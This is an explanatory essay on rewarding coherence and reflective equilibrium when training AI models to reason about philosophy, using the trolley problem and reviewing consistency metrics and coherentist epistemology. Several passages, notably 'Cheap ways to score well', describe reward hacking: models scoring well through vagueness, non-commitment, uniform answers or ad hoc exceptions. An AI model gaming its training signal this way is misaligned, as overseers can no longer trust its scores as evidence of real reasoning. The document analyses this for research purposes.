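# Coherence and reflective equilibrium as training objectives for AI philosophical reasoning

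## What would it mean to reward a model for coherent philosophical judgments?

A coherence reward is a training signal that increases as a language model's answers become more consistent with one another, change less when questions are reworded, or support one another more. It is attractive for philosophy because most philosophical questions have no answer key. A developer who wants a model to reason better about free will, or about when killing is permissible, can still compare the model's answers with each other.

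### Prediction, reward and the missing answer key

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word or piece of a word in an enormous body of text. After each prediction, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the text that actually came next more probable. The resulting pretrained model has learned from both good and bad philosophical arguments, in whatever proportions the text contained them.

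The second stage usually includes reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the procedure adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, describes the principle as checking the answer rather than the steps, so nobody has to show the model how to solve an equation if a program can tell whether it got the right number. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of training a reasoning model, describes requiring the model to write its final answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that a simple rule could compare it with the known result. For these reasoning tasks, the company avoided using a second neural network as the grader because it had found that such graders are vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a model scores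 well on a training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the objective as a formula. In simplified notation, training tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

average of v(y, k) − β · D

Here y is the model's answer, k is the answer key, and v is the checker's verdict, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference version of itself, and β sets how heavily the drift counts. All the information about what is correct enters through k and the checker. The guide's list of domains with automatic checks does not include ethics or metaphysics. It covers mathematics (with proof checkers such as Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step), code, formal logic, factual questions that can be checked against a database, and games.

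AI has so far produced far more results in mathematics than in philosophy. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts containing 337 results on open mathematical problems, at an average of about three hours of computing each (Weinberg (2026), in *Those OpenAI Math Results*). Two days later, the Cambridge philosopher and computer scientist David Strohmaier wrote on Daily Nous, a news site for academic philosophers, that there was still no well-documented case of an AI system solving a philosophical problem (Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*). The difference may have several causes, but the missing k is an obvious candidate.

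Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call a question conceptual if it has no realistically accessible true answer to check against and no widely accepted method for settling it, though people can make progress on it by argument. One example is whether the best moral theory is utilitarianism, which holds, roughly, that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare. Many topics mix conceptual questions with other kinds. In voting theory, what properties a good voting rule should have is a conceptual question, but whether a given list of such properties contains a contradiction is a mathematical one. A coherence reward can be applied to the second kind of question, because a computer can sometimes establish that several claims contradict each other even when nobody can establish which of them is false.

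Another way to get a training signal without an answer key is to ask people which answers they prefer, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats such feedback as still necessary wherever no objective check exists. On a philosophical question, however, raters' preferences reflect their own philosophical views. Cooper and colleagues try to avoid this problem by having experts rate arguments rather than conclusions. Someone who accepts utilitarianism and someone who rejects it can agree that an objection about infinite amounts of welfare misses a version of the theory restricted to finite cases. Their dataset holds 951 critiques, rated on criteria such as how central the attacked point is and how well the attack succeeds. Rating is slow, taking five to fifteen minutes even for a short text, and one person, Emery Cooper, supplied 946 of the 1,458 ratings. An automatic coherence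 score would need far less of this labour, which is a good part of its appeal.

### Four claims about two trolleys

A small example will do for most of what follows. It comes from the trolley problem, which moral philosophers have argued over since papers by Philippa Foot in 1967 and Judith Jarvis Thomson in 1976. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one case a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the other the bystander stands on a footbridge, and the only way to stop the trolley is to push a person off the bridge into its path. Consider four claims:

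- (a) One may divert a trolley onto one person to save five.
- (b) One may not push a person off a footbridge to save five.
- (c) The cases do not differ in any morally relevant way.
- (d) Cases that do not differ in any morally relevant way get the same verdict.

Many people find each of these claims plausible on its own. But (c) and (d) together imply that diverting and pushing get the same verdict, and by (a) that verdict is "permissible", which contradicts (b). A set of claims is consistent if they can all be true together, so this set is inconsistent.

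Giving up any one of the four restores consistency. Someone who drops (a) concludes that one may not divert the trolley either, and someone who drops (b) concludes that one may push. Someone who drops (c) holds that the cases differ in a relevant way, perhaps because pushing uses a person's body as a means of stopping the trolley and diverting does not. Someone who drops (d) can give like cases unlike verdicts, but loses the rule that lets anyone argue from one case to another.

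A pure consistency score rates these four very different moral outlooks the same. If a model must call each claim true or false, there are sixteen possible combinations of answers. The model contradicts itself only if it accepts all four claims, or if it accepts (c) and (d) while rejecting both (a) and (b). The other fourteen combinations pass, including the odd view that one may push but may not divert, as long as the model also says that the cases differ. A model that took no position on any of the four claims would also pass.

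Coherence requires more than consistency, because the claims must also support, explain or predict one another. This requirement can distinguish between some repairs that are equally consistent. Suppose a model rejects (c) and offers no account of the difference. Its claims are consistent but don't support each other. If it adds the principle that one may not use a person as a mere means, its claims become more coherent. The principle explains why pushing is wrong and diverting may not be, and it predicts that a surgeon may not kill one patient to give organs to five others. But the rival repair can be just as coherent. A model that rejects (b) can add the principle that one should minimise deaths, which explains both of its trolley verdicts and predicts that the surgeon may kill the patient.

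A model has reframing invariance if it gives the same verdict when someone rewords or reorders a case without making any relevant change. A model lacks it if it approves of diverting the trolley when the question mentions the five people saved but disapproves when the same question mentions the one person killed. Developers have to decide which changes are relevant before they can test for this property, although it looks like the most mechanical one to test because a program can generate the rewordings. Claim (c) is that moving from the side track to the footbridge changes nothing relevant, so a developer who included the two cases in a test as variants of one question would already have taken a side in the dispute.

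Reflective equilibrium, a term from John Rawls's 1971 work, is the state a person reaches by adjusting general principles and considered judgments to each other until they no longer conflict. Considered judgments are those made with confidence in conditions that favour good judgment. The equilibrium is narrow if only the principles and judgments have to fit together, and wide if the person also weighs rival principles, the arguments for them and background theories.

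*Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) maps reflective equilibrium onto ordinary model training, with pretraining text standing in for initial judgments and human feedback for considered ones. The analogy is loose because in ordinary training the people who write and rate the examples do much of the considering, whereas a coherence reward would push the model to adjust its own answers to fit each other.

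### Test, filter, reward

People who speak of using coherence to improve a model's reasoning may have any of three procedures in mind, and they carry different risks.

Coherence can be used to test a finished model without changing it. An evaluator asks about the side track and footbridge versions of the trolley problem in twenty wordings, asks whether the cases differ, and counts the contradictions. How much the evaluator learns depends on whether coherence goes along with accuracy. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary experiments in which coherence-based measures were a better proxy for truthfulness than the verdict of a language model judge.

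A coherence filter selects among a model's answers while the model is in use. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the simplest version, self-consistency, which samples many lines of reasoning on the same question and takes a vote on the final answer. A more ambitious filter could discard any essay whose premises contradict each other. Neither filter changes the model's parameters, so each can only choose among outputs the model already produces.

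Using coherence as the reward changes the model itself. The score takes the place of v(y, k) in the formula above, and every adjustment pushes the parameters towards whatever raised it. Qiu and colleagues study methods that come close to this, and they give "coherence" a technical meaning. For a list of answers a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, it is

log p(a₁) + log p(a₂ given a₁) + log p(a₃ given a₁ and a₂) + …

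where p is the probability that the model assigns to each answer once it has the earlier ones in view. A high total means that the answers are easy to predict from one another. This is a different thing from freedom from contradiction. Many people accept both (a) and (b), so a model steeped in human writing may find that pair highly predictable whatever it goes on to say about (c) and (d). Still, the results they set out to explain are striking: several methods of this family have matched the accuracy of ordinary training on correct labels without using any labels. Such a comparison is only possible on questions where somebody holds the correct labels, so it leaves the philosophical case open.

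Using a coherence test as a reward also makes a good score weaker evidence of careful reasoning. If a model scores well on a coherence test that played no part in its training, one natural explanation is that it reasons carefully. A model trained on that score may instead have found an easy way to agree with itself, such as being vague.

### Why people want such training

*Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (Carlsmith 2026) gives the fullest recent account of why it matters how AI systems handle philosophy. According to Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, one thing philosophers do is work out how a concept that people apply confidently in familiar cases applies in unfamiliar ones. They propose an analysis, test it on odd cases, and revise the analysis or sometimes their verdict on a case. Carlsmith notes that this closely resembles out-of-distribution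 generalisation, a standard problem in machine learning in which a model must handle inputs unlike those it trained on. Advanced AI systems will have to apply concepts such as honesty and harm in situations that no human has faced, and people will want them to do so in ways humans would endorse on reflection.

Carlsmith's central example is manipulation. Most people agree that brainwashing is manipulative but are much less sure about emotional rhetoric. A system that can predict very accurately how a person will respond to anything it says cannot always settle a doubtful case by asking them. It may foresee that the person will answer one way under one framing and the opposite way under another, so its choice of framing would determine the answer. (The person's judgments would then fail reframing invariance.) The system therefore needs its own good understanding of manipulation, and Carlsmith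 thinks a systematic error in that understanding could be catastrophic for humanity.

He divides the problem into capability and disposition. He expects capability to arrive more or less by default, since a system that surpasses humans across the board will know how humans reason about ethics. The harder part is getting it to reason that way when it could reason differently. He is careful not to overstate the problem. It takes no subtle philosophy to recognise that lying about one's motives or killing everybody is bad, many philosophical mistakes do little harm, and an AI in doubt can often ask.

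Carlsmith does not propose a coherence reward. The work he recommends includes collecting excellent examples of philosophical reasoning, improving human evaluation of it, and letting AI systems reflect on their own frameworks under containment. But his argument does give a reason to want some such signal. Evaluators in forecasting or safety engineering can at least practise on cases whose outcome is known, while in ethics that kind of feedback never comes. He also aims for "human-like" philosophy, because he doubts that there is always an objectively correct way to extend a concept, say from our existing moral practices to medical experiments on pigs. On that view, a coherence reward should be judged by whether it leads to the verdicts humans would endorse on reflection. The trolley example is still a problem by this standard, because a consistency score measures neither human endorsement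 nor truth.

Some readers objected in the comments below the essay. One suspected that it would be a mistake to build reflective equilibrium into the definition of the philosophy AI systems should do, and cited philosophers who reject the method. Another argued that philosophers disagree so widely that much of human philosophy must be wrong, and some of its methods must be too.

In November 2026 the philosopher Graham Clay described Pensatura, a working prototype he is developing with Caleb Ontiveros (Clay (2026), in *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*). The aim is "philosophy on demand", fast enough to inform real decisions. One of his examples is an AI laboratory deciding how much authority to give a research system that helped to design the tests it has passed. Pensatura coordinates many AI tasks that search sources, develop arguments and examine objections. It records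 each argument with its premises and an explicit claim about how they support the conclusion, and objections can target that claim too. Lean checks the arguments that the system has formalised. The system processes about two billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day.

If (a) to (d) were formalized, Lean could instantly confirm that they conflict. The rest of the system would have to choose which to give up, and what would count as choosing well is still unsettled. Clay asks philosophers to help work out the conditions under which such a system would be a success. Justin Weinberg, who edits Daily Nous, introduced the post with his own doubts about treating philosophy as a matter of producing answers.

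Strohmaier is optimistic because AI agents can follow far more of the connections between questions across philosophy than a human can. A claim in metaphysics may depend on one in semantics or physics, and agents can trace these connections while formalising published theories and looking for counterexamples. He expects the best results where something can be verified, as in decision theory and formal epistemology. For the rest of philosophy, he expects AI to help establish which positions can reach a "rational equilibrium". This would identify coherent positions, so if both of the trolley principles above can be developed into stable systems, an exhaustive search will find both.

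Human judgment is still the usual standard. In the *AI Philosophy Competition*, which took entries until 31 October 2026, a committee of philosophers that includes David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves judges the AI-generated essays.

The worry about automatic alternatives is that reflection might only make a reasoner more coherent, in which case one who began with the wrong starting points could reason carefully and stay wrong. *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post by the pseudonymous Bentham's Bulldog for the research organisation Forethought, acknowledges this possibility but is hopeful on the whole. It puts the odds at perhaps 60% that the world could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. One of its reasons is an analogy with evolution, which never selected people for true philosophical beliefs and yet produced a general faculty of reason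 that arrives at some.

Two models trained on the same coherence reward from slightly different starting points could reach opposite conclusions. One might hold that it is permissible to push the man off the footbridge, and the other that it is wrong because it uses him as a means. If each model bases its verdict on a principle and keeps to that verdict however the case is worded, both receive full reward. Yet if there is a truth about the footbridge case, at least one of them is mistaken, and the reward doesn't indicate which. Such training might still tend to move models towards true judgments, or it might only make their initial views more consistent. Which of these it does is partly a question about the nature of coherence and partly an empirical one.

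## How can coherence be turned into a score?

Training procedures work with numbers, so a developer who wants to reward coherence has to choose how to calculate it. Researchers have counted contradictions, measured how far credences depart from the laws of probability, recorded how often a model's verdict changes, and estimated how well answers support one another. These measures can give conflicting results for the same model, and all of them require some work by people or other models.

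### Counting contradictions

The simplest score is the share of pairs of claims that contradict each other. A set of n claims has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the four trolley claims make six. None of these pairs is contradictory; for instance, (a) and (b) can both be true if the two cases differ. A model that accepts all four claims therefore gets a perfect score, 0 out of 6, even though the four can't all be true. Checking triples wouldn't help, because any three of the claims are consistent.

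*Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks* (2025) responds to this weakness with a network that scores a whole set of statements at once. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) has a language model judge selected subsets and uses its answers to narrow down which claims are responsible for any inconsistency. Checking every subset soon becomes impractical because a hundred claims make 4,950 pairs but 3,921,225 groups of four.

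A logic solver can find joint conflicts among claims if someone first turns the claims into formulas. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, used one to screen moral dilemmas that a language model had extracted from classic novels. The model wrote one formula for the situation and one for each of two duties. The solver then checked whether a person in that situation could fulfil either duty but not both. Of 185 candidates, 156 passed. The solver checks only the formulas, so a dilemma will still pass if the model overlooks a way out of the situation.

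Asking a language model to find contradictions avoids the formulas but introduces other errors. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) looked for conflicting rules in documents that describe how an AI model should behave. One method flagged 221 conflicts, of which 3 were real. A stricter method, which made the checker describe a concrete situation where both rules apply and argue that no response could satisfy both, flagged 13, of which 5 were real. In training, a false alarm would penalize a model for holding two compatible views. Checkers also miss contradictions. When *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) gave models contradictory descriptions of where fictional places were, GPT-4o noticed the problem 15% of the time and the reasoning model o4-mini 99%.

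### Credences that do not add up

A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, from 0 to 1. The laws of probability require a model's credences in a claim and in its negation to sum to 1, so one natural measure of the violation is

|p(A) + p(not A) − 1|

A model with a credence of 0.6 in each has a total of 1.2 and a violation of 0.2.

The usual explanation of what is wrong with such credences involves betting. Suppose a person treats a credence as the fair price of a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true. They will pay 1.2 for the two tickets, exactly one of which will pay out, and so lose 0.2 whatever happens. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that credences are immune to Dutch books exactly when some probability distribution fits them. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using the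 size of the best Dutch book as a penalty in evaluation or training:

L = the largest value, over all stakes b, of the bettor's worst-case profit Σ bᵢ(tᵢ − pᵢ), where Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the model's credence in claim i, and tᵢ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. In the example, L is 0.1 because the bettor makes 0.2 on two tickets.

This penalty can detect a joint contradiction that a count of pairs misses. At least one of the four trolley claims must be false, so coherent credences in them cannot sum to more than 3. If a model has a credence of 0.8 in each, the total is 3.2 and L is 0.05. But a model with a credence of 0.75 in each passes, even though its credences make each of the four claims likely. Andrews stresses that coherence is not sufficient for good behaviour, because beliefs and preferences could fit the axioms and still be terrible.

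Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use a logarithmic version for models that predict events. With p for the credence in a claim and q for the credence in its negation, the violation is

−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

Credences of 0.6 and 0.6 score about 0.04, four times the threshold for a failed check. The logarithm makes the penalty larger for errors near certainty. Credences of 0.5 and 0.6 miss the required total of 1 by 0.1 and score 0.01, while 0.89 and 0.01 miss it by the same amount and score 0.057.

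Applying any of these formulas requires knowing how the claims are logically related. Paleka and colleagues used a language model to reject question pairs that were not true negations of each other. Negations are easy to get wrong in ethics. For example, the negation of "one may not push" is "one may push", not "one ought to push". One must also choose how to measure the model's credences. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested two methods on the open model Qwen3.8-27B, using the same questions. The negation violation was 0.293 when the credence came from the probability of the model's first token and 0.122 when the model stated it in words. Andrews adds that the answers must come from a single point of view. He suggests giving the model one role for each batch of questions, because it is unclear whether answers given in different roles should agree.

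### Counting flips

To measure reframing invariance, an evaluator rewords or reorders a question and counts how often the verdict changes. This rate can be defined in more than one way. Suppose a model judges the side-track case in twenty wordings and calls diverting permissible in fifteen of them. The flip rate is 25% if the evaluator counts the wordings that depart from the most common verdict (5 of 20), but 39% if the evaluator counts the pairs of wordings that receive different verdicts (75 of 190).

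A model that samples its output at random can answer the same question differently twice, so some flips are not caused by changes in wording. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) measured this noise first. They took 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and collected 129,156 verdicts on altered versions from four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the models judged the same unaltered dilemma more than once, their verdicts differed 4–13% of the time. Trivial edits, such as a change in the weather, produced flips in 7.5% of cases, which is within that range, while retelling the story from another point of view produced flips in 24.3%. The claim that the versions are equivalent rests on the judgment of two reviewers, who checked 100 of the altered dilemmas and found that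 all of them preserved the core conflict.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separates what a model favours from the pull of the question's form. Imagine asking a model many times whether it approves of diverting the trolley, and many times whether it opposes it. Let p₊ and p₋ be the shares of answers that favour diverting under the first and second question. Then

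z = p₊ + p₋ − 1 and b = p₊ − p₋

where z estimates the model's stance and b the bias. If the model says yes to "approve" 90% of the time and yes to "oppose" 70% of the time, p₊ is 0.9 and p₋ is 0.3. That makes z 0.2 and b 0.6, a slight leaning towards diverting and a strong pull towards the word "yes".

### Measuring support

Support between answers is harder to reduce to a formula. One approach, used in the score that Qiu and colleagues study, is to test how well a model can predict the answers from one another. The evaluator must choose which answers to include and which model makes the predictions, and popularity can still inflate the score, as with the pair (a) and (b).

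Earlier work used similarity of meaning as a substitute. *Measuring Moral Inconsistencies in Large Language Models* (Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues, 2024) introduced semantic graph entropy, which scores how consistently a model responds to paraphrases of a moral question. The model answers each version and states the rule of thumb behind its answer. A second program then converts each rule into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Each rule becomes a point in a graph, the lengths of the lines between points reflect differences in meaning, and the score measures how disordered the graph is. *SaGE* (2024) rescales the score so that a higher value means more consistency. The method needs no answer key and no translation into logic. However, "one may push" and "one may not push" share a topic and nearly all their words, so the program may place them close together.

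### Contradictions in modal logic

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, went much further in translating free text, and reported contradiction rates of up to 78%. They compared answers only within a school of ethics, to test whether a model applies that school consistently. The schools were utilitarianism, deontology (which judges acts by duties and rules) and virtue ethics (which judges acts by the character they express).

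Four scenarios covered three kinds of moral tension. One set truth against consequences, with a person lying to their dying mother, who has dementia, about her husband's death. Another set fairness against efficiency, with a manager dividing money between busy and small libraries. The other two set emotion against cold reasoning. In one, a hospital director funds care for ten dying children instead of screening that would save fifty adults a year. In the other, a company must decide whether to dismiss a remorseful employee. For each scenario and school, the researchers wrote three prompts that added a sentence in that school's style and then asked, "Is this morally correct?"

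They gave the resulting 36 prompts to three small open models, GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. AI agents built on Google's Gemini, together with human annotators, translated the answers into modal logic, which has symbols for what is necessary, possible, obligatory or permissible. The researchers then compared the three answers in each set pair by pair. Converted from rates back into counts, their results are:

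| Conflicting pairs | Dementia | Library | Hospital | Dismissal | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 7 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 9 of 36 |
| Utilitarianism | 1 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 7 of 36 |
| Virtue ethics | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 3 of 36 |

The 78% comes from the top left entry, where seven of nine pairs conflicted. Over the whole study, 19 of 108 pairs conflicted, about 18%. The overall averages printed for utilitarianism and virtue ethics, 22% and about 14%, are higher than the averages calculated from the individual entries, 19% and 8%. A single model's rate for one scenario is based on three pairs, so one more or one fewer conflict changes it by 33 percentage points. Each model also answered each prompt only once, so there is no way to separate the effect of the framing from random variation.

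The prompts within a set are not really equivalent. In the dementia case, the question in one deontological prompt is whether lying to the mother is morally correct, while in another it is whether telling her the truth is. A model that answers no to the first and yes to the second is consistent. In the library case, the utilitarian prompts even contain different facts. One states that funding small branches greatly increases welfare, and the other states that dividing the money evenly reduces total library use, so a good utilitarian ought to respond to them differently.

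Some of the conflicts also seem to come from the translation. In one worked example, Llama wrote in one answer that the rightness of the lie depends on motivations and consequences, and in another that it depends on weighing honesty against harm and considering long-term effects. Nokhiz and colleagues count this as an inconsistency because one condition describes a state of affairs and the other an obligation, but both answers can be true at once. In the library case, Llama called funding small branches "morally justifiable" and later "morally correct", which the translation turned into an obligation. That obligation conflicts with Llama's second answer, that funding busy branches might be justifiable. The two answers don't conflict if the first means only that funding small branches is permissible.

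### Stronger models

All three models were well behind the frontier, and newer models give more consistent answers when a prompt is only reworded. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and three other models gave matching verdicts on 90–100% of paraphrased pairs. But with only ten pairs, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points.

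More demanding tests still find plenty of inconsistency. Huang ran 1.35 million trials on twenty dilemmas with ten frontier models in 23 configurations, and every configuration showed at least one bias from the form of the question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of 0.91 out of 1 towards the word "no" and the option printed last. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning looked almost unbiased on the same test, at 0.08. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, the model showed a bias of 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed. The yes/no test had missed this because it cannot separate a bias towards affirming from a bias towards a particular word, and the two can cancel out.

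*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tests whether a model's preferences are coherent. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. If it prefers A to B, the improved A to A, and B to the improved A, its preferences are circular, even though no two of them conflict. The researchers wrote seven versions of each outcome, from worst to best. They audited 146 of these sets to check that the better versions really were better, and kept 100. They then compared each version with thirty fixed alternatives. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one. GPT-5.4 passed 41.3% of comparisons without reasoning and 58.6% with it, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed 74.3% with reasoning. The test is strict because one small drop in how often the model chooses a better version counts as a failure.

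Extracting a bare verdict from free text now works well. Huang had models state their decisions in their own words, then used judge models from two families to classify those decisions. The judges agreed on 99.3% of the answers and never assigned opposite verdicts. Translating a whole argument into logic, as Nokhiz and colleagues tried, is much harder.

### Cheap ways to score well

A model can score well on most of these measures without reasoning well, most easily by being vague. If it answers "it depends on the circumstances" to every version of the trolley problem, its verdict never changes and no two answers conflict.

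A model can also avoid contradicting itself by not committing to an answer. In *Coherence Under Commitment*, Mohammad and Hasan (2026) asked small models whether a set of premises proves a claim, and separately whether it proves the claim's negation. They measured contradiction as max(0, p + q − 1), where p and q are the probabilities that the model answers yes to each question. A model that gives 0.1 to both has a contradiction score of zero. Qwen2.5-3B's average score was only 0.025, but it reached a definite conclusion on just 7.4% of the examples. They therefore report p + q as a separate commitment score. Rewarding commitment alone would encourage overconfidence, because some premises prove neither the claim nor its negation, and a low total is then correct.

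Prompting alone can have a similar effect. When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues put four selected examples in a model's prompt, reversing the order of the options flipped 2.1% of its verdicts, down from 14.3%. With the examples, the model also declared 32 scenarios impossible to resolve, up from 5, out of 587 that have a generally agreed answer.

A forecaster can also pass many coherence checks by giving the same answer to every question. Paleka and colleagues point out that always answering 50% passes their checks on negation, on paraphrase and on how evidence should change a forecast. By their formulas, it passes seven of the ten checks and fails three, which involve conditional probabilities or splitting a claim into mutually exclusive parts. They suggest choosing at random from many kinds of check, or having an adversary look for checks the model is likely to fail.

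Ad hoc exceptions are harder to catch. A model can accept (a), (b) and (d) but deny (c) by treating footbridges as a special case, then do the same with the next case that causes trouble. A solver will find no contradiction, and the verdicts can stay the same under every rewording. A measure of support should penalise these exceptions because they predict nothing about new cases, but it can do so only if the evaluator includes cases for which the model has not already made exceptions.

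## Does agreement among beliefs make them more likely to be true?

Suppose a model answers questions about the trolley cases without vagueness or ad hoc exceptions, so that its answers support one another. This agreement might be a reason to believe the answers, or it might only show that the model's view is well organised. Philosophers have debated the same question about human beliefs for more than a century.

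### Coherence as a source of justification

If someone gives a reason for a belief, another person can ask for a reason for that reason, and so on. The chain must go on forever, turn in a circle, or stop at beliefs that need no support from other beliefs. Foundationalists hold that it stops, for example at what a person sees or remembers. The American philosopher Laurence BonJour rejected the picture of a chain in a 1985 book. His view, a form of coherentism, is that a system of beliefs is justified as a whole by its coherence, and a single belief gets its justification from its place in the system.

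BonJour required much more than consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* lists his conditions: the beliefs should not make each other improbable, many strong inferences should connect them, they should not divide into unrelated clusters, and they should leave few anomalies unexplained. He gave no rule for weighing these conditions against each other, so if one system is better connected than another but leaves more anomalies unexplained, his account doesn't determine which is more coherent overall. A developer who wanted to use his account as a reward would have to invent the weights.

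Donald Davidson defended a related view in a 1983 paper, arguing that only another belief can be a reason for a belief. A sensation can cause someone to believe that it is raining, but a sensation is not a claim, so nothing follows logically from it.

Coherentism about justification is easy to confuse with the coherence theory of truth, which holds that for a claim to be true is for it to belong to a suitable coherent system. If that theory were correct, rewarding coherence would directly reward truth. BonJour rejected it and held that a belief is true if it corresponds to the world. Davidson's paper is titled "A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge", but Brons (2016), in *Putnam and Davidson on Coherence, Truth, and Justification*, argues that it is better understood as a theory of justification, and Davidson later wrote that he would change the title. Anyone who separates truth from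 coherence in this way needs an argument that coherence leads to truth.

### Isolation and rival systems

One classic objection is that coherence is a relation among beliefs, so a set of beliefs could be highly coherent without any connection to the things they are about. Olsson (2002) remarks in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* that a well-composed novel is usually untrue but may be far more coherent than reality.

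The other objection is that any coherent system has incompatible rivals that are equally coherent. Bertrand Russell gave the best-known example in 1907. William Stubbs, a historian and bishop of Oxford, had died of natural causes a few years earlier. Russell argued that the claim "Bishop Stubbs was hanged for murder" could also belong to a coherent system. The system would need further claims, such as that the newspapers covered up the execution and the mourners were in on the secret, but coherence alone doesn't rule these out. Russell was attacking the coherence theory of truth, but his example is as much a problem for coherentism about justification, on which both stories about the bishop would be equally justified.

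BonJour tried to answer both objections by building contact with the world into his theory. Some beliefs come to a person without inference, such as the belief that there is a red book on the desk. He called these cognitively spontaneous, and he required a justified system to treat a reasonable variety of them as reliable. He also required that somebody actually hold the system and that it stay coherent in the long run, as new spontaneous beliefs keep arriving. A person who sincerely believed in the hanging would keep coming across letters, records and obituaries that did not fit. BonJour thought that few invented systems, if any, would stay coherent under these conditions.

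However, BonJour wrote that the requirement guarantees "at least apparent input from the world", and Hauptli (2013) objects in *Supplement to Hauptli's Lectures on BonJour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* that apparent input is not enough. BonJour had already come to the same view in *Haack on Justification and Experience* (BonJour, 1997), where he gave up thoroughgoing coherentism because a made-up system can include the claim that its own spontaneous beliefs occur and are usually right. To tell such a system from a genuine one, a person has to be directly aware of which beliefs are actually occurring, and a strict coherentist cannot appeal to that awareness. He still expected the correct theory to have a large coherentist component.

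Davidson's reply came from the theory of interpretation. To work out what a stranger's words mean, an interpreter has to assume that the stranger's simplest beliefs are mostly about the things that cause them. If the stranger says the same word whenever a rabbit runs past, the interpreter will naturally translate it as "rabbit". An interpreter who found the stranger wrong about nearly everything would have good reason to doubt the translation. Davidson concluded that most of anyone's beliefs must be true, so a belief that coheres with the rest has a presumption in its favour. Even if the argument works, it is too general to help much here. Someone can be right in most of their beliefs, including those about trolleys, tracks, bodies and death, and still be wrong about whether one may push a man off a footbridge.

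BonJour's reply doesn't transfer easily to a coherence reward either. A model's closest equivalent to spontaneous beliefs about ethics is the answers it gives before coherence training, and the reward changes those answers. The model also receives no stream of new observations about the footbridge case that could correct a system that has reached the wrong verdict.

### Lewis's witnesses

The most promising argument for a link between coherence and truth comes from the philosopher C. I. Lewis. In 1946 he described several rather unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each report alone may be weak evidence, but their agreement can make the story very probable. Lewis argued that because there are many ways to be wrong, witnesses who had not conferred would be unlikely to tell the same false story.

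A little arithmetic shows how strong the effect is. Suppose that one of ten people, all equally suspect, committed a robbery. The odds that Steve did it are 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. Three witnesses each answer the question "Was it Steve?" A witness says yes 80% of the time if it was Steve and 20% of the time if it was not, so each yes is four times likelier if the claim is true. When the witnesses are independent, the factors multiply:

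odds after the reports = (1/9) × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64/9

That is a probability of 64/73, or about 88%. One yes would have raised it to only 31%, and two to 64%.

Suppose that the second and third witnesses just repeat what the first one told them. Their reports would have been the same whatever Steve did, so each contributes a factor of 1. The odds are 4 to 9 and the probability stays at 31%. In a passage that Olsson quotes, Lewis dismissed as absurd the idea that unreliable reporters could serve the truth if they "got together and fudged their stories into agreement".

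The calculation relies on conditional independence: once we know whether Steve did it, learning one witness's answer must not change how likely another is to say yes. It also relies on individual credibility, so each report alone must make the claim at least a little more probable. Lewis insisted on this second condition, but BonJour denied that it was necessary. If the witnesses are as likely to say yes when Steve is innocent as when he is guilty, each factor is 1, and the probability stays at 10% however many witnesses agree. Given conditional independence, then, agreement can make a claim more probable only if the individual reports already have some credibility. The philosopher Michael Huemer published a proof of this kind in 1997, and Olsson generalised it in 2002.

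BonJour could fall back on denying that the witnesses have to be independent in quite this sense, and Huemer later thought that coherentists could do so. In a 2011 article, which he summarises in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, he replaced conditional independence with a weaker condition. Given that the first witness says yes, the second must be more likely to say yes if the claim is true than if it is false. He also reinterpreted the idea that a single report is worthless to mean that one witness's yes leaves the claim's probability unchanged when the other witness does not also say yes.

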